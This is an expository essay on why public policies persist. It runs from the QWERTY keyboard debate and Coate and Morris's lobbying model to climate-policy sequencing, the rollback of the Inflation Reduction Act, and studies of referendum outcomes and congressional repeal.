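Increasing returns may leave everyone with an inferior option, and for years the standard example was the typewriter keyboard. According to David, Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied in 1867 for a patent on a machine whose typebars jammed when struck in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington acquired the manufacturing rights in 1873, and its mechanics completed the QWERTY layout, which put all the letters a salesman needed to type TYPE WRITER in one row.

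QWERTY was still open to challenge at the start of the 1880s. There were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and other makers were developing designs without typebars, which did not need the layout. Some of these designs used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words.

In David's account, QWERTY won because of touch typing, which typing teachers developed for Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s. Employers then wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had. Changing the keys on a machine was becoming cheap, but retraining a typist was expensive, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

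David concluded that competition had led the industry to standardise on "the wrong system". His main evidence was the keyboard layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. He reported that US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

This part of the story has not held up well. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) reviews typing experiments and other records and finds virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. According to *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a page on an MIT website, the Navy's experiments were biased at best and fabricated at worst. Earle Strong's properly controlled test for the General Services Administration in the mid-1950s did not confirm the Navy's result. *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) argues that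 QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as AZERTY and QWERTZ, met their users' needs highly efficiently. David may still be right about how typists and manufacturers converged on one keyboard, but he lacks good evidence that it was an inferior one.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis also have a more general objection, which would apply even if QWERTY were slower. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) distinguishes three ways in which the past can shape the present. First, an early choice may last without doing harm, as when a boy parts his hair on the left on a whim and does so for life. Second, people may choose sensibly on the information they have and later wish they had chosen differently. Liebowitz and Margolis do not consider this inefficient, because nobody could have known better at the time. They reserve that word for the third case, a remediable error, in which somebody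 knew of a better option and had a feasible way to reach it for a net gain, but it still did not come about.

Liebowitz and Margolis expect such errors to be rare in markets because people can make money by correcting them. In one of their examples, firms choose between two towns, each of which becomes more profitable as more firms arrive. The first firm would earn 10 in town A and only 4 in town B, but B becomes more profitable than A if many firms go there. In Arthur's model, everyone would choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that somebody owns the land. If a hundred firms are coming, a single owner of the land in A could profitably spend up to 1,450 on attracting them, and a single owner in B could spend up to 2,090. The owner in B can therefore pay the first firms to accept low early earnings and recover the money from later rents.

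Video recorders are a real case in which an early lead did not last. Sony began selling its Betamax machine in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for about two years. VHS machines then arrived with longer playing times, and by the middle of 1979 they were outselling Beta by more than two to one. By 1983 Beta's share of world sales was down to 12 percent. Buyers preferred the longer playing times, and the companies behind VHS had recruited enough partners to convince buyers that the format would last.

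Pierson accepts that this argument has considerable merit for firms choosing products, but denies that it rules out path dependence in politics. Policy advisers care whether an error could have been avoided, but a historian explaining why two countries differ has to account for the error either way. Nobody can patent a good institution either, or raise venture capital to build one and profit from it. Liebowitz and Margolis take for granted the property rights and capital markets that make far-sighted investment profitable, but these are themselves institutions that only some countries developed.

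Their test is still useful for policies because it separates two kinds of lock-in. Suppose a new policy would be worth $10 million a year more than the current one, a gain with a present value of $200 million at 5 percent interest. If conversion would cost $300 million, the country should keep its current policy, even though it would have done better to choose the other one at the start. If conversion would cost only $120 million, the country would gain $80 million by switching. A critic who calls the old policy's survival a mistake therefore needs to show that the gain from switching exceeds the cost of conversion, not just that another policy would have been a better first choice.

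It is hard to decide what to count as a cost. Liebowitz and Margolis include the cost of getting people to agree. If bringing all the users of a format together would cost more than they would gain, then in their view no feasible improvement was missed. In politics, the same reasoning would treat a lobby's resistance or a legislator's fear of the next election as a cost of change, and almost any policy that survived would count as efficient. It is more informative to compare the costs of conversion with the gains first, and then ask who stands in the way. In the example, $80 million is available to compensate the losers, but nobody owns the policy as a landowner owns a town, so perhaps nobody will organise the deal.

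Liebowitz and Margolis note that politicians who redistribute wealth may deliberately make the arrangement costly to alter, to hold the parties to a bargain. In an encyclopedia entry on path dependence, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) report no empirical support for lock-in to inferior outcomes in private markets, but add that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". Their criticism seriously weakens the claim that markets often get stuck with inferior technologies, but it leaves open how often governments get stuck with inferior policies. Pierson gives good reasons to expect governments to correct their mistakes more slowly than firms do.

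### The trouble with explaining change

The theory gives many reasons for policies to last, but it may not easily explain why many of them end. The share of red in the urn eventually settles, whereas politics keeps changing. The political scientist Kathleen Thelen, among others, has criticised accounts of path dependence for being too static.

Pierson calls this a sensible challenge. He answers that change continues on a self-reinforcing path, but within limits, until something weakens the process that keeps people on it. North likewise insists that people had real alternatives at every stage, and calls path dependence a way to "narrow conceptually the choice set". In another paper, North describes institutional change as "overwhelmingly incremental", because existing rules and organisations depend on one another.

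People may also leave a path that becomes more rewarding every year, if an alternative improves faster. North remarks that pirates may eventually find settlement and trade more profitable than piracy, as the Vikings did.

These answers are reasonable, but they can become circular. If a scholar says that a policy lasted because of positive feedback and ended because the feedback weakened, no outcome could prove her wrong. She has to identify the mechanism in advance and say what would weaken it. For example, if a complicated tax survives because clerks and accountants have learned to operate it, software that does the work for them should make the tax easier to replace. If the tax remains just as hard to replace, something else was keeping it in place.

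Such tests are hard to apply to large institutions. Pierson admits that path-dependent arguments involve many variables and few cases, and that even a careful research design may be adequate only for fairly simple arguments. He expects better results from studying events that happen often, such as the formation of interest groups. *Policy Feedback*, a more recent survey of the field, still lists explaining both continuity and change among the tasks for new research. This includes explaining how policies change without repeal, as when inflation or new technology alters the effect of a rule whose text stays the same.

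## Sunk investment: where the two accounts meet

Coate and Morris combined the two explanations, organised lobbying and adjustment to a policy, in a formal model. They circulated it as a working paper in 1995 and published it in the *American Economic Review* in 1999.

The paper uses its model to answer its own objection that a lobby able to keep a subsidy could presumably have won it anyway. Past adoption matters only if it raises what the beneficiary would pay for the subsidy or lowers what politicians want in return. In the model it does both, because the beneficiary has moved.

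### A firm that moves

A single firm can operate in sector A or sector B. A policy raises profits in B but costs citizens more than the firm gains. For example, A might be exporting and B making goods that compete with imports, with a tariff as the policy. The firm can change sectors in either of two periods, but each move costs an amount s, for instance to retool a factory.

Each period, a policymaker decides whether the policy will be in force. He cares about social wealth, which is the firm's profit plus the citizens' gains and losses, and about his own consumption, which the firm can increase with a contribution. Citizens don't lobby, because each of them loses too little for lobbying to be worthwhile.

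Suppose the firm earns 10 in A. In B it earns 14 with the policy and 6 without it. Moving costs 3, the policy costs citizens 9, and the policymaker values a dollar of contributions as much as a dollar of social wealth. What happens in the second period depends on where the firm is when it begins:

| | Firm starts in A | Firm starts in B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's profit with the policy | 14 − 3 = 11 | 14 |
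| Firm's profit without it | 10 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Most the firm would pay for the policy | 1 | 7 |
| Social wealth with the policy | 11 − 9 = 2 | 14 − 9 = 5 |
| Social wealth without it | 10 | 7 |
| Contribution the policymaker needs | 8 | 2 |

A firm in A would pay at most 1 for the policy, but the policymaker will not supply it for less than 8, so the policy fails. A firm in B would pay up to 7 and needs to pay only 2, so the policy survives.

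The firm's willingness to pay rises by 6, or 2s. Half of the increase arises because a firm already in B no longer has to pay to move there, and half because losing the policy would force it to pay to move back to A. The policymaker's price falls by the same amount, because ending the policy would now use up resources on a move.

The first-period policy determines where the firm locates. If the firm starts in A and the policy is in force, moving to B earns it 11 in the first period and 12 in the second, after a contribution of 2, for a total of 23. Staying in A earns it 20. Without the policy, it could still move early in the hope of winning the policy later, but it would earn only 3 in the first period and 15 in total. It therefore moves only if the policy is already in force. The policy is in force in the second period if and only if the government adopted it in the first, as the counterfactual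 test requires.

If moving costs nothing (s = 0), the history makes no difference. The firm would pay 4 for the policy whichever sector it starts in, and the policymaker would need 5, so the policy would fail in both cases. A greedier policymaker might accept 4, but he would accept it whichever sector the firm started in.

In the taxi example discussed earlier, a driver who buys a permit for $1 million has transferred money to the previous owner, and she can use the same car and skills if the city lifts the limit, so her s is close to zero. The model therefore gives little reason to expect a taxi limit to outlast the conditions that produced it, whereas a tariff that has led firms to build many steelworks should be much harder to remove. Coate and Morris predict more generally that policies should persist more where people have sunk more investment in response to them.

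The surviving policy in the example is also a mistake by the strict standard of Liebowitz and Margolis, because ending it would raise social wealth from 5 to 7 even after the firm has paid for its move.

The result depends on several assumptions. The policymaker has to care about both money and the public. With these numbers, a policymaker who would not give up even 2/7 of a dollar of social wealth to gain a dollar himself refuses the policy wherever the firm is located, and one who would give up more than $8 always grants it. Voters must also be unable to respond to the first policy by electing someone more honest. If citizens could organise and make contributions of their own, they would outbid the firm and the policy would fall.

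When many firms benefit from a policy, each may leave the lobbying to the others, so the policy can lapse even though it is worth more to the firms together than they would have to pay to keep it. A policymaker will also replace the policy with a cash grant, even after a firm has invested under it, if there is a limit to what he will take from citizens and the grant would give the firm more for the same burden.

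### Refusing a useful policy because it would last

Coate and Morris use the model to show that people may reject a policy that would briefly benefit everyone. In a new example, the firm earns 10 in A, 16 in B with the policy and 6 in B without it. Moving costs the firm 2, and the policy costs citizens 15 in each period. In the first period only, citizens also gain 16 from having the firm in B, perhaps because its products relieve a wartime shortage.

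A policy that lasted one period would leave everyone better off. The firm would earn 16 and then 10, less 4 for moving twice, for a total of 22 instead of 20. Citizens would gain 16 and lose 15. But once the firm is in B, it would pay up to 8 to keep the policy, and the next policymaker needs only 7 to keep it. The policy would therefore stay, and citizens would lose 14 overall.

The first policymaker anticipates this. Over two periods the policy would reduce social wealth from 20 to 16, so he wants a contribution of at least 4. The firm knows it will have to pay 7 in the second period, so it will offer no more than 3 in the first. He refuses, and everyone forgoes the temporary gain.

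He would behave differently if he were sure of re-election, because he could expect to collect the 7 himself. Voters therefore do best to vote out any incumbent who adopts the policy.

An expiry date would not solve this problem. The policy in the model already lapses after one period, and the next policymaker renews it because the firm pays him to, much as Congress repeatedly renewed the Wool Act. A binding promise from the next policymaker to refuse renewal would help, but he has no reason to keep such a promise once the firm has moved.

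Coate and Morris call this outcome a political failure, a term Besley and Coate (1995) also use. They apply it only when a feasible alternative would make everyone better off. By that definition, a wasteful subsidy that passes and survives is not a political failure, because ending it would hurt the firm.

The argument shows that such failures can happen, but not how often. They are hard to observe because the evidence would be a good temporary policy that nobody adopted. Governments do adopt temporary measures that turn out to last, such as Pennsylvania's flood tax, so politicians are either less far-sighted than the model assumes or less worried about permanence.

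The same mechanism can help a reformer. Suppose the World Bank lends money to a country on condition that it suspends a subsidy. If the suspension lasts long enough for the firm to leave the subsidised sector, the firm will no longer be willing to pay enough to bring the subsidy back, and the reform can outlast the loan condition. But a firm that expects the subsidy to return soon may stay and wait, in which case it will be willing to pay as much for the subsidy as before.

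### Past spending and present assets

People often describe this mechanism as the effect of "sunk costs", a phrase Pierson (2000) considers unfortunate. To economists, a sunk cost is money that can't be recovered, so a sensible person ignores it when choosing what to do next. Pierson argues that earlier choices do matter to present ones, because the adaptations people have made keep yielding benefits and an alternative might require massive new investment.

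The firm in the model ignores the 3 it spent on moving when deciding how much to offer to defend the policy, as economists recommend. If a government grant had paid for the move, it would still offer up to 7. If a fire destroyed its factory in B, and rebuilding there cost 3 while returning to A cost nothing, it would offer only 1, although it had spent as much as before.

The asset that the spending left behind is therefore what matters. A rule-specific asset is equipment, skill or organisation that earns a return only while a given rule is in force. A machine that makes a part which only the rule requires is almost entirely specific, while a desk in the compliance department is hardly specific, since any office can use it.

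Such assets, like the exhaust-testing stations in the earlier example, also wear out, and the firm has less reason to defend the policy as the time to retool approaches. The investment can hold the policy in place for decades only if the firm keeps renewing it, which the firm will do only if it expects the policy to continue.

### When a complying firm defends a restriction

The policy in Coate and Morris's model pays the firm. A restriction costs firms money, so it is less obvious why any of them would defend it after complying. The usual explanation, that they have already spent the money, repeats the sunk-cost mistake.

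Suppose a rule requires factories to filter their smoke, and one firm has already installed filters. Let r be what it pays each year to run them, which it would save if the legislature repealed the rule. Let a be the extra profit it earns each year because some of its rivals are unprepared and have to cut output or pay penalties. If repeal itself would cost the firm nothing, then:

yearly gain from keeping the rule = a − r

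The firm has reason to defend the rule only if a is greater than r. With an advantage of $5 million a year and running costs of $3 million, it is $2 million a year better off under the rule, whatever it paid for the filters. With an advantage of $2 million and the same running costs, it would gain $1 million a year from repeal, even if the filters had cost $200 million.

Past investment still weakens the firm's opposition to the rule. Before the firm installed its $20 million filters, it expected the rule to cost it $4 million a year if all its rivals complied too. That included $1 million a year for the money tied up in the filters, at 5 percent interest. Now that the filters are installed, that money can't be recovered, so repeal would save only $3 million a year, a quarter less. The firm will support the rule only if it hurts rivals more than it hurts the firm.

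That advantage may be brief. If the rivals install filters after three years, a firm that was gaining $2 million a year begins to lose $3 million a year. By the end of the fifth year, its losses have cancelled its gains. If it expects the rule to be permanent, it may prefer repeal from the start. The firm will defend the rule for longer if the rule keeps out new competitors, who must each buy filters before they can sell anything, or if repeal would force the firm to retool.

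Tesla, the electric-car maker, is a clear case of a firm defending existing rules. In 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to repeal its greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles, together with its 2009 finding that these gases endanger human health. *Tesla urges Trump not to repeal vehicle emissions rules, climate finding* (Shepardson, 2025) reported that Tesla asked the agency to keep both. Carmakers that beat the standards can sell credits to those that miss them, and the rollback could have cost Tesla billions in credits, according to CBT News' *Tesla urges the Trump administration to preserve vehicle emissions standards*. Tesla also spends little on meeting the limits because its cars have no exhaust, so its *a* was very large and its *r* was small.

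General Motors, which had also been moving towards electric cars, took the other side. Fast Company (2025) reported that GM was still aiming to meet its own 2035 target for the switch when it lobbied the Senate to end California's ban on new petrol cars, which was due to take full effect the same year. GM also enlisted its employees, telling them that the standards threatened its business by "undermining consumer choice and vehicle affordability." The Senate voted to revoke the federal waiver that had let California set stricter rules. Trellis' *Why General Motors lobbied against its own EV goals* (2026) puts the company's 2025 lobbying at $20 million and credits it with helping to overturn both state and federal rules.

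The condition offers a plausible explanation of GM's behaviour. A company that still sells many petrol cars loses money when a rule limits those sales. GM's electric-car factories were not very specific to the rule, so after repeal it could keep building electric cars at whatever pace its customers wanted.

Tesla's position supports the condition but is weak evidence about persistence, because Tesla set out to make electric cars and would probably have favoured such standards anyway. Better evidence comes from the first Trump administration, when some carmakers resisted the rollback of President Obama's fuel-efficiency rules because they had invested in cleaner technology to meet them. Dodyk (2024), in *Inefficient Policies in the Green Transition*, cites this as a case of a rule changing what firms want. The change did not last across the industry. By September 2025, a group representing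 nearly every carmaker other than Tesla was asking for a rollback.

### Investment as a strategy in climate policy

Some scholars of climate policy recommend using this mechanism deliberately. Many economists regard a carbon price as the cheapest way to reduce emissions, but industries that burn a lot of fuel can often block one. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, observe that California and the European Union began instead by supporting clean technologies. This support made the technologies cheaper and created businesses that stood to gain from further emissions cuts. The political scientist Nina Kelsey calls the result a "green spiral", in which a growing clean-energy industry supports stricter policy, which in turn helps the industry grow.

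Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017), in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, list four barriers that an early policy might lower: high costs, opposition from established industries, weak institutions, and the fear that other countries will not do their share. They say that a scholar who claims one policy prepared the way for another has to show that a barrier existed, how the first policy lowered it, and that the stricter policy followed as a result. They concede that this is very hard to establish rigorously.

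Germany is one of their main examples. In 2000 it guaranteed producers of renewable energy a generous price, and the industry grew quickly. A 2017 reform made most new projects compete in auctions, and in 2021 Germany put a price on carbon from heating and transport. In Dodyk's reading, the subsidy built support for a more efficient policy. The order of events fits that reading, but cheaper solar panels and wind turbines might have made a carbon price acceptable even if nobody had lobbied for it.

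Dodyk adds a model of how the strategy could work in a legislature. Each district has either polluting or clean industry, and its representative votes for its economic interests. If 60 of 100 districts are polluting, for example, a carbon tax alone would fail by 60 votes to 40. The government therefore offers a low tax and a subsidy for any district that converts to clean industry. If at least 11 polluting districts convert, clean districts will hold a majority in the next period. They will then support a full carbon tax, because they share in the revenue and pay none of the tax. Even if a party opposed to climate policy wins power, that majority can stop it from lowering the tax.

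The plan needs clean technology that is productive enough and cheap enough to install. The districts that were clean from the start must also agree to the subsidy, which they will do only if carbon-tax revenue covers it. If the government cares too much about the climate, everyone expects a high tax later, so more districts convert and claim the subsidy. The subsidy may then cost more than the tax raises, in which case the plan fails. A risk that the government will lose power can help the plan start, because fewer districts convert.

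Expectations can also partly replace the subsidy. When the government is sufficiently committed, the model has a second possible outcome, in which firms expect a carbon price, invest accordingly, and so create the majority that votes for it. Dodyk suggests that a net-zero target might matter in this way even without legal force.

Dodyk builds on Coate and Morris's treatment of investment. Their policymaker refuses a useful policy because its effects will last, while Dodyk's adopts an inefficient policy for the same reason.

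Sequencing also requires more of investors than Coate and Morris's model does. Their firm only has to defend the policy it already has, whereas the owner of a subsidised wind farm is expected to accept the end of the subsidy and support a carbon tax. She may do so because a carbon tax raises the price of electricity from coal, which makes her wind farm more valuable. A firm whose plant is profitable only with the subsidy will fight to keep it. Meckling and colleagues therefore warn that early policies may hand out excessive rents and lock in the wrong measures. Whether a subsidy leads to a better policy depends on whether the assets it creates would also earn money under that policy.

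The largest recent trial of the strategy, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, went badly. It offered American firms tax incentives for clean investment worth up to an estimated $730 billion over ten years. According to CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate*, districts with Republican representatives were due to receive 85 percent of the investment and 68 percent of the jobs, and this was intentional. In January 2025, *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) identified 32 Republicans in Congress who might oppose full repeal, partly because of the money going to their districts.

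That summer Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which rescinded most of the 2022 Act's grant and loan programmes and restructured its tax credits, ending many of them much earlier (Bermel 2026, *Glass Half Full*). Republicans represented 17 of the 20 districts that stood to gain the most investment from the clean manufacturing credit, and all 17 voted for the bill, The Spokesman-Review reported. So did all 14 remaining Republican signatories of a letter asking the Speaker to preserve the credits, according to Breakthrough Journal's *After the Green Vortex*. Some of them may have softened the bill before voting for it, which the final vote cannot show. But these votes are hard to reconcile with Dodyk's assumption that legislators follow their districts' economic interests.

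One reason may be that few people connected the investments with the law. The Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up*, by Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd, compared counties that received clean-energy factories with similar counties without them, and found no gain for the Democratic presidential candidate in 2024. It also draws on interviews with people around two Ford battery plants, in Michigan and Kentucky. Many believed that repeal would not endanger the plants because Ford had already spent too much to pull out. In December 2025 Ford announced that it would turn both plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many of the Kentucky workers.

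These people treated past spending as a guarantee that the investment was safe. In Coate and Morris's model, the firm lobbies because its investment will lose value without the policy. If people around a factory think the investment is safe either way, they have no reason to defend the policy, however much money was spent. Union leaders in the construction and electrical trades did see that the plants depended on the policy, but many of the plants' future workers had not yet moved to the area. Opponents already lived there, and in Michigan they won seats on a township board.

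DeSmith's *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* reports similar findings from three national surveys in 2024, with more than 5,000 respondents in total. People who lived near a clean-energy project were more likely to know about it but no more likely to credit President Biden. Across all respondents, 49 percent said their governor was at least partly responsible for such projects, and 41 percent gave Biden some credit.

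This evidence weighs more heavily against a spiral driven by voters than against Coate and Morris's model, which concerns a firm that knows exactly what a policy is worth to it. The Act was also a weak test of local investment induced by policy, because the Kentucky plant dates from 2021, before the law existed, and both states had offered large incentives of their own.

### What the two accounts now share

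Once public choice includes the cost of moving, it shares a central claim with historical institutionalism: people invest in response to a policy, and their investment makes the policy harder to abandon. The cost s in Coate and Morris's model is a set-up cost of the kind Arthur described for technologies. Both accounts predict that a policy that prompts large, specialised investments will outlast one that only transfers money. In both, the original outlay is irrelevant once the asset has lost its use.

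The two accounts still differ on whether a policy needs a lobby to survive. In Coate and Morris's model, the policy lasts only as long as the firm keeps paying for it through political contributions. In Pierson's account, learning and coordination can make people reluctant to change a policy even when no organised group defends it. A ban on political contributions should therefore end the policy in Coate and Morris's model but have little effect on one sustained by learning and coordination.

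The timing also differs. The firm's willingness to pay rises by 2s when it moves and does not rise after that, so a single firm's investment produces persistence without path dependence in the narrow sense. The policy becomes harder to repeal each year only if new firms keep moving into the favoured sector or existing ones keep adding specialised equipment. Pierson's other sources of increasing returns, especially coordination, can keep growing after every firm has moved.

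The accounts also make different assumptions about foresight. Coate and Morris's politicians know that a policy will last and sometimes reject a good one for that reason. Pierson's politicians care mostly about the next election and can commit their successors to a course that nobody chose for its long-run effects. The first assumption implies that governments adopt too few temporary policies, and the second implies that they adopt many policies without considering how hard it will be to end them.

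## What studies of surviving policies show

Coate and Morris's model shows how a policy can survive because a government once adopted it, but a model can't show how often that happens. The best evidence comes from comparing referendum measures that barely passed with ones that barely failed, since bad weather on polling day might have reversed either result.

### Close votes since 1900

In *Persistence in policy* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 policies that American states had put to close referendums since 1900. He used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a threshold. He took measures that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50 percent, and traced whether each policy, or a version of it, was in force in later years.

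Just under 80 percent of the measures that narrowly passed were in force a hundred years after the vote, compared with just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed. Persistence, as defined earlier, is the difference, about 40 percentage points. If failing a vote never causes a policy to be in force later, then of every 100 policies, about 40 would be in force and 20 absent whatever the result, and the vote decided the other 40. So about half of the surviving winners would probably exist today even if they had lost. Coate and Morris's objection, that a group able to keep a policy could have won it anyway, seems to hold for only that half.

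The day after the vote, the gap between the share of narrowly passed measures in force and the share of narrowly failed ones is 100 percentage points. It takes about fifty years to halve. At that rate it would be 25 points after a century, but it is still about 40, so most of the change comes early. Many of the failed measures passed within the next few years or decades, and then the catching up levelled off. Repeal was rare throughout. Over a century, a fifth of the measures that had passed were lost, a net loss of about one in 450 each year.

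Freitas-Groff gives the example of income tax, which Oregon has and Washington does not, seemingly because of choices made nearly a century ago. Even that difference has begun to narrow. In March 2026 Washington's legislature approved a 9.9 percent tax on income over $1 million, according to ITEP, a tax-policy institute.

Freitas-Groff rated each measure's importance and also used official forecasts of its effect on state finances. Neither predicted how persistent the measure would be, which suggests that these policies do not last simply because they are too trivial to remove. Leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete made the gap larger, because legislatures often repeal such laws. The pattern was much the same across topics and for policies of the left and the right. Smaller samples of congressional legislation and of referendums outside the United States looked similar.

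The century figure needs some caution because it depends on the oldest measures in the sample. A paper finished in 2023 can follow a policy for a hundred years only if the vote took place before the mid-1920s. Freitas-Groff also counts a policy as absent if the state achieved much the same thing by a different route. He thinks such substitutes matter little because they should be more common in some fields than in others, and he found no large differences between fields, but he doesn't rule them out.

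A close vote also gives direct evidence only about policies on which voters were almost evenly split. *Structural Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) uses votes on school spending to develop a way to extend such results to measures that win or lose by more. Freitas-Groff studied states that require more than a simple majority, where a measure can fail narrowly even though most voters backed it. The results were broadly similar, though noisier. In a simulation he added to a later version of the paper, persistence after a century was about a quarter smaller for measures with more than 55 percent support, because popular measures are more likely to pass eventually.

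### Trying again after a defeat

Local votes on buying land for conservation seem at first to contradict these findings. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) studied 1,640 of these votes, held in 1,031 American municipalities between 1988 and 2012. Over the next five years, places that had narrowly rejected a measure held 0.47 more votes on average than places that had narrowly approved one, and passed 0.28 more. Of the 0.47 extra votes, 0.3 came in the first year. Gill and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the municipalities try again after a defeat and more than a quarter succeed, though these shares are approximate because one town can hold several votes.

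Many supporters seem to have won by simply asking again, rather than by systematically redesigning their proposals. Towns that had lost asked for about 40 percent less money per head the next time than towns that had won, but this difference shrank and lost much of its statistical strength when Gill and colleagues looked only at close results. They also found no consistent change in the method of finance or the timing of the vote.

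The two studies can be reconciled. If 28 of every 100 defeated measures pass within five years, and nobody reverses the original winners, the gap between winners and losers is still 72 points. Freitas-Groff also found that many defeated measures pass early on, but he followed his for far longer. In the land votes too, places that lost their first vote never caught up, on average, with the conservation funding of places that won it.

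Second attempts change what a long-run comparison measures. *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (2023) illustrates this with elections to the US House of Representatives. A party that wins a seat may lose it two years later, so outcomes after four years reflect both elections. Similarly, the 40-point gap measures the effect of winning one particular vote, including the effects of whatever the losers do next.

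Economists can estimate what the gap would be if nobody tried again. Suppose that winning a vote would then raise the chance of having the policy decades later by 60 points. If 30 of every 100 defeated measures later pass, they gain the same advantage, and the observed gap falls to:

60 − (0.30 × 60) = 42 points

Freitas-Groff estimated an effect of around 60 points using a method of this kind, developed by Cellini, Ferreira and Rothstein. The method assumes that a first victory has the same lasting effect as a fifth. A campaign for a policy that nobody else is pursuing should matter more than one that helps pass an existing proposal, since the existing proposal's supporters might well have won a few years later.

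Policies that can be adjusted by degrees seem to persist less. Freitas-Groff examined bills that had failed in Congress and found that a weaker form often passed later, and taxes showed a similar pattern. *Redistribution Through Tax Relief*, a 2020 study of close local votes on property taxes, reports that passing a measure that let a town raise more tax appeared to lower the amount it raised in the long run. A town can undo the effect of such a vote by asking for less in later years, without reversing the vote itself.

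### Attention as a third explanation

Freitas-Groff argues that policies persist because people stop thinking about an issue after the vote. A measure tends to reach the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, so interest will usually be lower afterwards. This is an example of regression to the mean.

Suppose interest in a state's billboard rules is high enough for someone to organise a referendum in only one year out of fifty. If a proposed billboard ban reaches the ballot in such a year, the losing side will have to wait fifty years on average for a good opportunity to reverse the result. The result can therefore last for decades, even if most voters change their minds in the meantime. *Zach Freitas-Groff*, Stanford IRiSS's summary of the dissertation, concludes that many policies are out of line with social welfare.

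The study's main evidence for this is that policies persisted less if they had more news coverage before the election season or directly affected more people. Interest in such policies is more likely to last. The difference was modest but consistent with the explanation. The land votes fit too, since conservation groups and local officials remain interested in open space after losing a vote.

Freitas-Groff found no evidence that people changed their minds in response to a policy, or that policies created their own support over time. He saw some signs that passing a measure led to stronger measures of the same kind, or to a backlash, but the effects were small.

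These findings challenge both of the older accounts. If policy followed the present balance of interest groups, as in Peltzman's model, it should matter little which side won by half a percentage point in 1920. If policies lasted because people had grown attached to them, support should rise as a policy ages. The billboard ban can survive without a lobby and without the public adjusting to it.

The challenge to increasing returns is weaker than it may seem, because voters can stay just as divided over a tariff while the steelworks that grew up behind it become far more expensive to move. A referendum result would barely reflect how much one firm would pay to keep the tariff. Adjusting to a policy might also be one reason people notice it less, since someone who has planned her week around a Sunday shopping ban may no longer think of it as a policy.

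Voters' inattention can also help a lobby. A referendum temporarily gives voters a reason to study the kind of rule that, in Stigler's account, they usually ignore, so an organised group may find it easier to protect a policy once the vote is over. But lobbying can't fully explain why referendum results last, because defeated measures also stay defeated, and many of them would have harmed no organised group.

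### Pensioners who defend their pensions

The best-known evidence that a policy can create its own supporters comes from Social Security, the American public pension. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell traced how older Americans, once the most hard-pressed age group, became the most active in politics as the programme grew. The pension gave them money, more time because they could retire, and a reason to care what the government did. When politicians threatened the programme, its recipients mobilised to defend it.

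Campbell's most persuasive finding is that Social Security had its strongest effect on political participation among older people with low incomes, who depend on it most, even though rich people usually participate more than poor people do. Better health and education might explain why older people in general became more active, but they less easily explain why the effect was strongest among those with low incomes. There is no United States without Social Security to compare, so this evidence is less direct than evidence from a close vote.

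Policies can also discourage the people they serve from taking part in politics. Campbell notes that welfare recipients took part even less than their incomes and education would predict, which she attributes to the demeaning process of proving that they were poor enough to qualify. Her 2012 review of the research, *Policy Makes Mass Politics*, argues that a programme's effect on politics depends on how large and visible its benefits are, and on whether people can trace them to the government. The clean-energy factories built under the Inflation Reduction Act were hard to trace in this way.

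An average over 800 state measures could easily miss an effect like that of Social Security, because few ballot measures send millions of people a monthly cheque. The two sets of findings are compatible if a few large benefit programmes create their own defenders and most other policies last because nobody revisits them.

### When Congress repeals its laws

Another approach is to follow laws from their passage and record when they end. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, estimates the chance that a law will be repealed at each age, given that it has lasted that long. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (Ragusa and Birkhead 2015) applies this method to major repeals by the US Congress and counts 89 between 1877 and 2012, or about four for every three Congresses.

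Those repeals came in bursts. According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), they were more common when the majority party was united and when it had just won power after many years in the minority. Such a party has many laws it wants to undo. Repeals were also more likely when the distribution of political views in Congress had shifted since the law passed, and less likely when the House and the Senate were far apart politically.

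Ragusa, in *Undoing Past Policies*, gives three reasons why repeal is hard. First, legislators can bargain for a new law by adding something for each doubtful member, but a simple repeal only lets them keep the old law or remove it. Second, laws become entrenched through path dependence and the interest groups they create. Third, the party that passed a law treats it as part of its reputation and resists repeal even when the law is faulty. In sixty years of bills, repeals were less likely to pass either chamber than new laws, amendments, reauthorisations or spending bills, even after allowing for other differences.

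LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* describes an early version of the research, which found that a law's chance of repeal rises for about five Congresses, or ten years, and then falls steadily for the rest of its life. Ragusa later summarised the pattern by saying that repeal is most likely within ten years of passage and much less likely afterwards.

Increasing returns could explain the later fall in the risk of repeal, but not the early rise. If people began adjusting to a law at once, or if attention to it faded over time, the risk should be highest in the first year. The most likely reason for the rise is that the coalition that passed a law is still in office when the law is new, and its opponents need time to win a majority.

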